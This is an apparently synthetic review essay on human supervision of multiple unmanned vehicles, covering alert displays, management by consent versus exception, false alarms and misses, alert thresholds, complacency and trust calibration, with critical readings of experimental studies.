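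Participants completed 97.3% of their 170 tasks with the new display and 95.4% with the old one, leaving about five tasks undone instead of about eight. Their pupils were also smaller on average with the new display, which may indicate less mental effort, but its colour changes could also have affected pupil size. Ranking alerts by deadline seems to help when tasks last only seconds, though the benefit was small because participants already completed almost every task with the old display.

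### Monitoring an aircraft and a ground vehicle

In most of these studies the alert identifies the vehicle that needs help, but an alert can also indicate where a danger is coming from. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting this information to 18 students and research staff. Participants watched one simulated vehicle at a time, either a car or a small drone. After about ten seconds a sound warned them of danger, and up to three other vehicles closed in from about 50 metres away. Participants then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order.

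In one condition, participants searched four camera views on three large monitors. In another, the monitors were off and participants wore a vest that vibrated at a point matching the direction of each approaching vehicle. In the third, they had both the monitors and the vest. The sound played in every trial, so the experiment compared a general alert, which left people to search for the danger, with an alert that also showed its direction. It did not test alerting against unaided monitoring.

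Participants rated their workload about 18% higher for the drone than for the car. They also rated their situation awareness lower. But the two findings overlap heavily because of how the questionnaire works. It has three questions on how demanding the situation is, four on how much attention the person has available and three on how well the person understands it. If $D$, $S$ and $U$ are the average ratings for these groups, the score is

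$$\text{SA} = 3U + 4S - 3D$$

With the monitors alone, the average awareness score fell from 21.3 for the car to 16.0 for the drone. Greater demand lowered the score by 5.6 points and poorer understanding by 2.1, while higher ratings for attention raised it by 2.4. Most of the apparent loss of awareness therefore came from people reporting that the drone was more demanding, which their workload ratings had already shown.

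The comparison also doesn't show that aircraft are harder to supervise in general. Dangers could come from 14 positions at three heights around the drone, but from eight positions on one level around the car. A drone flying alone over open water might well be easier to watch than a car in traffic or a boat in a busy harbour.

The vest raised situation awareness scores without increasing workload. (Wang and colleagues give two averages for the car with both monitors and vest, 23.69 and 25.45, and only the second matches the component ratings.) More surprisingly, participants supervising the drone rated their awareness much higher with the vest alone, when they could see nothing, than with the monitors alone, which showed four camera views (21.5 versus 16.0).

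This makes sense if participants were mainly rating how easy it was to answer the questions about number and direction, which the vest made much simpler. It doesn't mean they would have made better decisions. An operator can't tell a fishing vessel from a floating barrel by a vibration on the left shoulder, and would still have to look at the video before choosing a turn. The experiment supports adding direction to an alert to shorten the search, but gives no reason to remove the video.

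Every trial also contained a danger that arrived within seconds, so the participants never had to stay alert through an uneventful hour. Staying alert for that long is a large part of the difficulty in supervising by exception.

### When the software can act without approval

Experiments on authority test whether software should act by itself or wait for the operator. The two best-known results for unmanned aircraft seem to conflict. In the target-finding experiment mentioned earlier (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002), 12 people supervised one, two or four simulated aircraft and did best under management by consent.

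*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a fuller account of the MIT four-aircraft experiment discussed earlier, which seemed to favour management by exception. The management-by-exception group, whose software armed and fired the weapons, had the highest average mission score and the least waiting. But each group had only three people, and the overall difference in scores was not quite significant (p = 0.076). In the busier session, the management-by-exception group clearly beat only the group that received suggested schedule changes.

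Giving the software more authority did not clearly reduce workload. NASA-TLX ratings barely differed between the groups. Mitchell and colleagues also timed how quickly participants answered questions from a simulated commander, assuming that people with attention to spare would answer sooner. The management-by-exception group was about as slow as the group working from a table of text, even though the software handled arming and firing for the management-by-exception group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators had to work harder to keep track of what the aircraft were doing.

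The same group received the highest ratings for situation awareness, particularly for understanding what was happening, but the way awareness was measured weakens this result. The researchers had planned to use participants' answers to questions about the mission, but dropped them because they did not match ratings based on observed performance. One of those ratings counted how long aircraft waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. Software that fires automatically reduces this waiting whether or not the operator understands what is happening, so the rating favoured management by exception.

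The main drawback that Mitchell and colleagues report is that management by exception led to more strikes on targets that new orders had removed from the list. They describe the operators as complacent. The evidence for this is very weak. The 12 participants made only eight such errors in total, and the group with the text table, which had to give every firing command itself, made the most. The differences between groups were far from significant (p = 0.878).

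The three operators in the management-by-exception group had nominally 15 chances to make this error and correctly cancelled an action 13 times, leaving about two wrong strikes. In eight of the 13 cancellations, they removed the target from the aircraft's plan instead of using the veto button, even though this took more steps. This suggests that they understood the new orders and were not just reacting to a countdown. Two wrong strikes would be unacceptable in a real operation, but two errors among three operators can't show that a veto makes people less careful than an approval button would.

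The results of the two experiments are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the MIT experiment had no group that worked by consent. It tested levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but not level 5, which is consent. Mitchell and colleagues treated the group that received suggested schedule changes as the nearest match. But those suggestions concerned when to attack, and operators still had to arm and fire each weapon themselves. In a real consent group, the system would have proposed firing and operators would only have had to approve.

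The kind of decision the software took over probably matters as well. Each MIT session had 19 targets, so automatic arming and firing could save the operator up to 38 commands. If approving each command took ten seconds, management by consent would take more than six minutes of a 30-minute session. The MIT software followed fixed rules and was likely to be wrong only when orders changed, about three times in the busier session. In the experiment by Ruff and colleagues, the software deliberately gave some participants wrong advice 5% of the time. An operator who has to approve each action has an obvious chance to catch such mistakes.

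Management by exception makes most sense for frequent, predictable actions whose errors are minor or reversible. If boat 3 slows down to arrive on schedule, asking for approval would waste the operator's time, since the operator can easily speed it up again. Firing a weapon is also predictable in the MIT simulator, but a wrong strike can't be undone, so saving time is a poor reason to remove the approval step.

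### How often should the software ask for a decision?

The MIT group with suggested schedule changes shows how a helpful prompt can consume attention. To spread out busy periods, the software suggested asking the commander to postpone a target. The chance of approval depended on how many seconds remained before the target's deadline, $t$:

$$P = 1 - e^{-t/450}$$

A request made 15 minutes ahead had an 86% chance of succeeding, but one made a minute ahead had a 12% chance. Participants knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but they didn't know the formula. Many kept asking until the last moment, which Mitchell and colleagues attribute partly to people overestimating small probabilities.

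Operators had some reason to keep asking. Each answer took five seconds, so an operator could make 12 requests in the final minute. If the simulator decided each one independently, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 58%. But the operator would have spent the whole minute on one target while three other aircraft flew on. Postponing the target could also make the aircraft late for its next one. A better display would have shown the effect on the other aircraft alongside each suggestion, or stopped offering the request once little time remained.

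Software that plans for the whole fleet can produce prompts even faster. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) describes a simulator in which each vehicle bids for tasks according to how much they would add to its plan. The vehicles compare bids with their neighbours, and each task goes to the highest bidder. Four vehicles could divide ten tasks in under a second. A person might need 20 seconds to judge whether the new plan was better than the old one, and in that time the software could produce 20 more.

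*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) tested three rates of replanning in a simulator of this kind and found that rapid replanning could cause high workload and make the whole system perform worse. The worst results were associated with operators who ignored the software's prompts and imposed frequent new plans of their own. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software and performed better.

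The experimenters set the replanning rates, so they can reasonably attribute differences in results between the rates to the prompts. They can't be as confident about the effect of ignoring prompts, because participants chose whether to do that, and those already struggling might have been more likely to. Still, frequent prompts can clearly take up much of an operator's time. If boat 4's software offers a new route every 30 seconds and each takes 20 seconds to consider, that one boat takes up two-thirds of it. It would be better to prompt only when the new plan is much better than the current one, or when the current plan will fail.

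Consulting the operator too rarely can also hurt performance. In the experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues, human guidance improved performance by up to 50% on some measures, although it did not significantly help with tasks that required fast, precise calculation. The vehicles planned their searches only four waypoints ahead because planning farther ahead rapidly increased the computation required. They could keep searching nearby areas and miss a more promising one farther away. An operator could notice this and order a search there.

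A mediocre plan is unlikely to raise an alert when every vehicle is healthy, on its route and carrying out the plan. An operator who looks at the fleet only when alerted would miss the chance to improve the plan. This is one of the better arguments for some continuous monitoring even if alerts are reliable, although the experiment tested human guidance of a planner and did not compare operators with and without alerts.

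### Quiet watches

The experiments so far have lasted from a few minutes to about an hour, and most kept people busy. But in an eight-hour watch at sea, the ship detector would produce only three alerts at the strictest threshold in the earlier calculation. If the vehicles rarely broke down, the operator could have almost nothing to do for hours.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised a team of simulated vehicles for four hours. The simulation needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and they spent almost half of the time distracted.

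Distraction did not always ruin performance. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. That person returned to the screen often enough to help the software when necessary. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

This suggests that expecting unbroken attention for a whole watch is unrealistic, and that regular brief checks may be enough. But whether they are enough depends on how quickly the vehicles need help. An operator who looks at the screen every ten minutes can safely adjust a search plan that will last another hour, but could not be relied on to help boat 3, which is four minutes from hitting a fishing vessel, unless an alert brought them back in time. The experiment also had no group that monitored continuously without software prompts,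 and such a group might have been just as bored.

Giving an operator more unmanned vehicles can relieve boredom, up to a point. In another of Porat and colleagues' studies, six experienced operators used two aircraft to watch a building and report the vehicles that entered and left. When two people shared the job, they found it so calm it was almost boring. A single operator with both aircraft found it challenging but not overwhelming. The single operator missed 2% of exits and 4% of entrances, compared with 2% and 3% for the pair. The pair reported the same vehicle more than once in 15% of cases, three times as often as the single operator.

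With four aircraft, however, some single operators felt lost looking at four video feeds and ignored at least one. This makes it hard to choose a fleet's size by its average workload, because enough vehicles to keep someone interested during a quiet night could be too many when a storm makes several raise alerts at once.

Cargo ships are an extreme case because they can sail for days without needing a decision. MUNIN, a European research project from 2012 to 2015, designed a shore control centre in which one operator would watch six autonomous ships. The software would handle normal sailing and alert the operator to problems it could not resolve. The design shows how its developers expected supervision by exception to work at sea, but it doesn't show whether a bored operator would take over well.

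### Coming back after an interruption

An operator who returns to a vehicle after an hour has to find out what has changed. The current display often can't show this. It may show boat 5 stationary outside a harbour, but not that the boat lost its radio link 20 minutes ago, stopped as programmed and then regained the link. An operator who assumes the engine has failed could waste several minutes on the wrong problem.

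Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014) tested an interactive timeline of past events as an aid for recovering from interruptions in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*. Participants commanded a simulated team operating unmanned aircraft, and the researchers interrupted them during the mission. Participants who had the timeline on a separate display recovered faster and more accurately than those without it.

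The result is a good reason to keep a history of events, but some kinds of history would help more than others. A log of every course change and sensor reading would give the returning operator a lot to search through. A short list, with boat 5's lost link at the top and the automatic stop below it, would show the operator within a few seconds why the boat is stationary.

Alerts also interrupt operators. In the robot search, even operators without alerts needed about 15 seconds to get their bearings and mark a victim after selecting a robot. If an operator in the invented fleet needed 15 seconds to get their bearings after each of the 16 alerts an hour, and another 15 to resume their previous task, the switching alone would take eight minutes an hour. Combining related alerts would save some of that time. Holding minor alerts until the operator finishes the current task would also help, but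 it is safe only if the software has rated their urgency correctly.

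## What happens when the alerts are wrong?

In theory, false alarms reduce compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, and missed problems reduce reliance, which is assuming all is well when no alert sounds. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, developed this distinction in the early 2000s.

If nine of the last ten engine alerts from boat 2 were false, an operator who is busy with video has good reason to finish with it before looking at the next alert. False alarms should therefore weaken compliance. If the engine has instead overheated twice without an alert, the operator has good reason to keep checking the temperature, so misses should weaken reliance.

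Weaker compliance delays the operator's response to real alerts. When reliance weakens, the operator goes back to the continuous monitoring that the alerts were supposed to replace, which leaves less time for other work.

### Alerts about faults on one simulated aircraft

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Each person flew one simulated aircraft, searched for targets and monitored gauges for system failures, with alerts that were sometimes wrong. Participants handled the failures worse when the alerts gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when the alerts missed failures. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance (responding when an alert sounds) and reliance (assuming all is well when none does) were relatively independent.

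In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of this work with 39 student pilots and tracked their eye movements. Each pilot dealt with ten system failures over nine flights. One group had no alerts and another had perfect ones. A third group's software made three false alarms and one miss, and a fourth group's made three misses and one false alarm. The pilots knew which kind of error to expect but not how often it would occur. The "busy" rows in the table refer to failures that occurred while a pilot was inspecting a target.

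| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Share of time looking at camera view | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Time from alert to first look at gauges, when busy | n/a | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Time to respond to a failure, when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

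Most of this fits the theory. Pilots who expected misses looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alerts at all, and looked less at the camera view. But when an alert did sound, they turned to the gauges as quickly as pilots with perfect alerts. Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 seconds to look, then about seven more to respond, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to checking whether the alert was true. (The two sets of times may not cover exactly the same failures. In the group without alerts, the average first look came later than the average response.)

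The last row is the most worrying for supervision by exception. The software that mostly made false alarms alerted pilots to nine of the ten failures, yet busy pilots using it caught fewer than half, compared with 92% for busy pilots who had no help. When pilots were not busy, every group caught every failure, and even the imperfect alerts cut response times from about seven seconds to just over three. An operator with eight vehicles needs alerts most when busy, which is when bad alerts did the most harm in this experiment. The percentages are rough, because each group had only about ten pilots and only some of the ten failures came at busy moments. The difference in speed between the two imperfect systems was still statistically significant (p < 0.01).

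The theory did not predict one of the eye-tracking results. Pilots who expected false alarms looked at the gauges about twice as much as those with perfect alerts, even while no alert was sounding, so false alarms seemed to have reduced reliance too. But their software also missed one failure in ten, which could explain some of the extra checking.

### When false alarms weaken both responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, avoided that complication by testing software that made only one kind of error. (They published the experiment in a journal in 2007, the date usually cited.) Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a single gauge. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the students had to calculate whether its value was within a permitted range that changed every 30 seconds. Half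 the 80 trials contained a failure.

| | Perfect alerts | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that raised an alert | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Normal trials that raised an alert | 0 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Trials the software judged correctly | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Alerts that were real | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Time to respond to a real alert | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

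Missed failures affected only people's reliance on the software. People whose software missed failures were worse at keeping the ball on target than those with perfect alerts, but responded just as quickly when an alert sounded. False alarms made people take four times as long to respond to real alerts. They also made people worse at telling failures from normal readings than those who had no software.

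False alarms hurt the joystick task as well. Tracking error before any alert sounded averaged 243 with false alarms and 182 with misses, though that difference was not significant. It was much lower with perfect alerts or none. (Dixon and colleagues give averages of 98 and 131 for those two groups but seem to have swapped them in the text.) The high error with false alarms is odd, because that software never missed a failure, so people could safely have ignored the gauge while it was silent.

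Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alerts may disrupt other work just by grabbing attention. False alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may come to distrust the software in general. Or people may look at the gauge early to judge the next alert faster. Dixon and colleagues doubted this last explanation because responses were slower in this group.

But the design gave people a strong reason to look early. The false-alarm software raised an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always within a few seconds of the same point, and each alert was only slightly more informative than a coin toss. Anyone who noticed this pattern would have expected to need the gauge reading soon. In a fleet where each vehicle raises two alerts an hour, an operator would gain much less by preparing for the next one, so false alarms might reduce reliance less than they did in this experiment.

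Other evidence supports this effect. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied how often alerts were right separately from how often silence was right. Compliance depended only on the alerts, as it should, but reliance depended on both. Dixon and colleagues also cite an unmanned-aircraft simulation in which false alarms from target-recognition software disrupted the operator's other tasks at least as much as misses did. They say an experiment with two or four aircraft found similar effects. Misses therefore seem to affect only reliance, while false alarms seem to affect both reliance and compliance.

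### What "70% reliable" measures

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 comparisons of performance with and without imperfect software, drawn from 20 studies. They fitted a line relating benefit to reliability, and the benefit reached zero at about 70% reliability. People often cite this as showing that alerts less than 70% reliable are worse than none.

Reliability here generally means the share of all the software's judgments that are correct, including the times when it correctly stays silent. If a share $b$ of cases are real problems, and the detection and false-alarm rates are $d$ and $f$, then

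$$R = b\,d + (1-b)(1-f)$$

This differs from the share of alerts that are real. By this measure, the ship detector in the earlier example is 95% reliable, yet only about 9% of its alerts are real because anomalies are rare. Software that never raised an alert would be 99.5% reliable on the same traffic, even though it would miss every anomaly. A detector can be above the 70% line even when an operator finds that most of its alerts are false, so a developer who reports 95% reliability hasn't shown that the alerts are worth having.

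Researchers also define reliability in different ways. Dixon and colleagues used the percentage of trials in which the system was correct, so 56% of alerts were real in one of their "60% reliable" systems and 100% in the other. In the eye-tracking experiment, "60%" meant four errors for every ten failures, ignoring the times the system was correctly silent. Under that definition, 75% of alerts were real in the group with mostly false alarms and 88% in the group with mostly misses.

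The 70% figure is uncertain even for the kind of task it came from. A separate meta-analysis estimated the threshold at 65%, with a broad confidence interval because results varied widely between studies. A single threshold also leaves out workload and the type of error, which both matter to a designer. In the eye-tracking experiment, the same imperfect alerts were better than none when pilots had time to spare but worse than none when they were busy. In the joystick experiment, software that was 60% reliable made people significantly worse at detecting failures if it raised false alarms, but not if it missed failures. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning that mediocre alerts can do harm, but it is a poor standard for approving a detector for rare events.

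### Differences between operators

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny studied operators supervising a team of four simulated ground robots. A software agent called RoboLeader coordinated the robots and recommended route changes as the mission developed. The researchers made its recommendations prone to either false alarms or misses, at 60% or 90% reliability. The type of error affected how well operators found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, all of which required them to scan a crowded display.

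Operators' attentional control also affected how well they handled several tasks together, especially secondary ones such as monitoring gauges and answering messages. Attentional control is a person's ability to focus on one thing and switch to another when necessary, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. In their wider account of the RoboLeader experiments, Chen and Barnes reported that video game experience affected multitasking too, and that people with better spatial ability did better at tasks that required visual scanning.

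An earlier experiment by Chen and Peter Terrence shows more clearly how people differ. Participants worked as both gunner and robot operator, with imperfect software to help them find targets for the gun. False alarms did more harm to people who rated their own attentional control highly, and misses did more harm to people who rated it low. A plausible explanation is that people who divide their attention well keep checking the scene themselves, so they catch many of the misses but have little use for software that keeps interrupting them. People who struggle to divide their attention may rely on the software and not notice the targets it misses.

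If that is right, the best alert threshold for one operator could be wrong for another. Letting operators choose their own thresholds may not solve this, because an operator who picks a strict setting to get fewer alerts may be one of the people least likely to notice the extra misses. These experiments varied the software's errors, but researchers can't randomly assign attentional control or years of gaming, so other differences between the participants could account for part of the result.

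### The cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

Researchers call it the cry-wolf effect when people have heard so many false alarms that they ignore real ones or respond to them late. Laboratory evidence for the effect is fairly strong, but participants in these experiments encounter more failures in an hour than most operators do in a month.

Field studies of unmanned vehicles can't yet show what happens when the alerts are wrong. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (Adams, Uriarte and colleagues, 2022), a review of about 100 papers for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found no field studies in which vehicles flew missions like those planned for one person supervising several aircraft. The best evidence from working control rooms comes from air traffic control, where software warns controllers that two crewed aircraft may come too close.

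Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, about 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to fewer of the real ones or respond more slowly, which suggests they had not learned to ignore alerts. Aircraft at those facilities did not lose their required separation more often, either. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

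This reassuring finding about false alarms doesn't transfer easily to supervision by exception. Air traffic controllers watch their traffic continuously and use the alert as a backup. They can often tell at once whether an alert is real because they already know where the aircraft are. An operator who turns to a vehicle only when an alert sounds lacks that knowledge and must either trust the alert or spend time checking it. Wickens and colleagues also compared facilities as they were, so busier traffic or more experienced staff could have hidden a modest effect.

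Air traffic controllers often get alerts they don't need. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at centres handling aircraft between airports were nuisances. They based this on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. A nuisance alert can be correct but concern something the controller has already dealt with.

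*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports an extreme case in West African upper airspace, where expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. That is about one false alarm a day and one real alert every five or six months. A controller could work for years without personally seeing a real alert, and so would learn almost nothing from experience about when to believe the system.

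### Do graded alerts help?

A likelihood alert shows the operator how probable a real problem is, for example using amber for "possible" and red for "probable". In principle, this gives the operator more information than any single threshold can. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the ship detector produces 42 alerts per watch, about 11 of which would also pass the stricter threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If those 11 appear in red and the other 31 in amber, about 29% of the red alerts are real, compared with only 1.5% of the amber ones. The operator could look at red alerts immediately and check amber ones in quiet moments.

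The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Colcombe's dissertation compared two-stage and three-stage alerts for people detecting conflicts between aircraft while doing a tracking task. Lowering the alert threshold made performance on the other work worse, and the likelihood alerts did not make up for this. One possible reason is that an amber alert still interrupts. Sound quickly drew people's attention to the conflict display at the expense of the tracking task, so a grade the operator learns only after looking may come too late to save any time. It would be better to announce red alerts aloud and add amber ones silently to the queue, although Colcombe's result doesn't show whether this would work.

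Results on the alert threshold also conflict. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that more false alerts reduced compliance but that performance on the other task improved. Both results are possible because a lower threshold produces more interruptions but fewer misses. An operator who is confident that the software will catch everything can concentrate on other work between alerts. Whether that outweighs the interruptions probably depends on how many alerts there are and how long each takes to check.

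### Raw data and grouped alerts

Operators can reject false alerts if they can see the data behind them. In the joystick experiment, people agreed with only 35% of false alarms because they could check the gauge, but checking slowed their responses to real alerts. The gauge required mental arithmetic, and a better display should make checking quicker. For boat 2, the alert could include a small temperature graph, so that an operator could see a sensor glitch as a single spike without opening another panel.

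Making data easy to read doesn't remove the problem, though. In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots responded slowly mostly because they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, and better gauges can't help an operator who hasn't looked at them yet. A graph inside the alert might help more than one elsewhere on the screen, particularly if the operator can see it without leaving the current task.

The evidence on grouping related alerts is less direct. Porat and colleagues grouped health readings into categories but did not vary the software's errors. Whether grouping would reduce the damage from false alarms depends on which of Dixon and colleagues' explanations is right. If the damage comes from frequent interruptions, combining five false alerts into one should remove most of it. If it comes from people losing trust in software that is wrong, a false combined alert would still reduce trust,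 and the operator may now distrust the whole group.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

If a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a miss costs $C_M$, and correct judgments cost nothing, the software should raise an alert whenever the probability $p$ of a real problem satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing a person in the water is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should raise an alert at any probability above about 0.1%. This is why designers of safety systems usually prefer low thresholds.

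The rule assumes that the operator responds equally well whatever the threshold, which the experiments contradict. The ship detector catches 95% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate and 83% at 1%, so the lower threshold looks safer. But suppose the extra false alarms reduce the share of real alerts that the operator acts on in time from 95% to 70%. The operator and software together would then deal with about 66% of anomalies at the lower threshold, compared with 79% at the higher one. In general, the lower threshold catches fewer anomalies if it reduces the operator's response rate by more than about 13%. (This ignores problems that the operator finds unaided.)

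Busy student pilots facing mostly false alarms detected fewer than half as many failures as those with perfect alerts, so a drop of 13% is plausible. But controllers with many false alerts showed no measurable drop. A designer therefore needs to measure how operators respond at several thresholds, with a realistic number of other tasks, instead of calculating the threshold from the detector's test results alone.

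Even a well-chosen threshold can become wrong as conditions change, as happened with ship traffic between winter and September, and operators may not notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses data that Tan and colleagues published in 2026. In their experiment, people inspected smartphone screens for scratches using software whose reliability fell without warning. Earlier analysis looked at when people first reported a failure. The new analysis estimates how far reliability had to fall for people to have a 50% chance of reporting a failure by a given point. Inspecting screens is very different from supervising boats, but a fleet operator needs the same kind of measurement.

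The software can record which alerts operators judged to be false, which would show a rise in false alarms within days or weeks. Misses would leave no such record, so someone would have to review a sample of the tracks that the software did not flag to find a rise in them.

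## When does trust become over-reliance, and can design correct it?

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which can be another person or a piece of software, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the operator then does, such as leaving boat 4 to follow its route unchecked.

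Trust makes operators more likely to rely on automation, but time pressure and convenience also affect reliance. An operator who distrusts the route planner may still accept its plans on a busy night because there is no time to make better ones, while another who trusts it may draw a short route by hand because that is quicker.

Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. On the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for at least 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

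To show that an operator over-relies on software, researchers need to know how often the software is wrong and what the operator does when it is. A trust questionnaire measures neither. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in their boats' obstacle avoidance at 6 out of 7, and neither looks at the cameras. The first supervises boats in open water, where the software has handled every encounter for a year. The second supervises boats in a harbour full of kayaks, which the radar often misses. Only the second is over-relying on the software, which their identical trust scores don't show.

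Operators can also behave differently with the same trust score. *Trust Us*, which compares the field's two most cited definitions of trust, proposes that people weigh trust against perceived risk before deciding whether to rely on something. An operator might therefore let the software choose a survey route but check its every move near a ferry.

Questionnaire answers about how dependable robots are may also partly reflect how much control people had, not just how well the software performed. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel and Pinciroli (2019) had 14 pairs of students direct eight real robots in a small construction task. The students tended to rank the robots as more dependable when both partners had the full set of controls than when each had a fixed role with fewer controls. The differences were small,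 but the robots used the same transport software each time.

A single score also hides resolution and specificity, two properties of trust that Lee and See consider important. Resolution is how much trust changes when the software's ability changes. It is poor if boat 2's obstacle detector drops from 95% to 70% accuracy and the operator's rating drops only from 6.1 to 5.9. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function. An operator may rightly trust boat 2 to keep to its route and doubt that it will detect a kayak, but a question about "the system" would combine these judgments into one rating.

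### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring automation less closely than the situation requires. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. An operator shows automation bias by approving, without looking at the chart, a turn proposed by the software that would put boat 3 on a sandbank. If boat 3's radar fails without an alert and the operator doesn't look at its cameras for an hour, that may be complacency.

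Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed complacency and bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and argued that attention plays a central role in each. Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. If the automation seems dependable, the operator gives more attention to the other work. As long as nothing goes visibly wrong, the operator has no reason to change back and may check the automation even less often. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

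The classic demonstration of over-reliance is an experiment published in 1993 by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Volunteers in a simplified cockpit simulation kept a marker on target and managed fuel while software dealt with engine faults. They caught only about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. People whose only job was to watch the engine display caught nearly all of them.

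An operator supervising by exception has other work to do, and the software may be right for weeks at a time, so the same problem seems likely. But the experiment doesn't show how large it would be, because the volunteers weren't professionals and had much less to lose than someone responsible for eight real vehicles.

### When checking less often is sensible

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. People have to divide their attention, and it makes sense to look less often at something that rarely fails. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault begins.

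A simple calculation shows how often an operator should check for faults that raise no alert. Suppose a check takes $c$ minutes, silent faults begin at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute, and each minute that a fault goes unnoticed is as bad as losing $L$ minutes of the operator's time. With checks every $\tau$ minutes, a fault goes unnoticed for $\tau/2$ minutes on average, so the total cost per minute is

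$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda L \tau}{2}$$

which is lowest when

$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}$$

If a check takes half a minute, boat 4 has a silent fault once in 100 hours and $L$ is 10, the best interval between checks is about 24 minutes. If silent faults become four times rarer, the best interval doubles to 49 minutes. An operator who follows this rule will sometimes leave a fault unnoticed for most of an hour without being complacent.

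Small departures from the best interval also add fairly little to the loss. Checking boat 4 every 15 minutes instead of every 24 raises it by only about 12%, so a researcher couldn't call either schedule a serious error. Checking every two hours makes the loss about two and a half times as high, which would be good evidence of over-reliance if the operator knew how often faults occurred and had time to look.

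Few experiments meet that standard, but some come close. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people a simulated process-control task and software that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, so they could count the ones people failed to check. People checked too few, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the fewest. These counts are much better evidence of over-reliance than a trust score. But checking every reading takes time, so a person who skipped one may have made a reasonable choice.

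A more convincing test would change the failure rate, tell operators about the change and record whether they adjusted. Under the formula, operators should check twice as often when faults are four times as common. The student pilots in the eye-tracking experiment described earlier adjusted in the right direction, looking at the gauges more when they expected the software to miss failures.

Eye movements alone can't show whether an operator is over-relying on automation, because people sometimes look at contradictory information without taking it in. Researchers also need to record whether people act on that information.

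### Trying to change operators' trust

Clare, Cummings and Repenning tried to influence trust directly in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Clare (2013) describes the set-up in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*. Forty-eight students and researchers at MIT each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets on land and water, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones when ordered. An algorithm divided the tasks among the vehicles. Its plans were good but not optimal, and operators could improve them by adding searches or asking for a new plan.

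After training, one group read six favourable comments from earlier users of the system, another read six unfavourable ones, including complaints that the algorithm made poor decisions, and a third read none. People who often played video games were more likely to overtrust the algorithm. Among them, those primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more.

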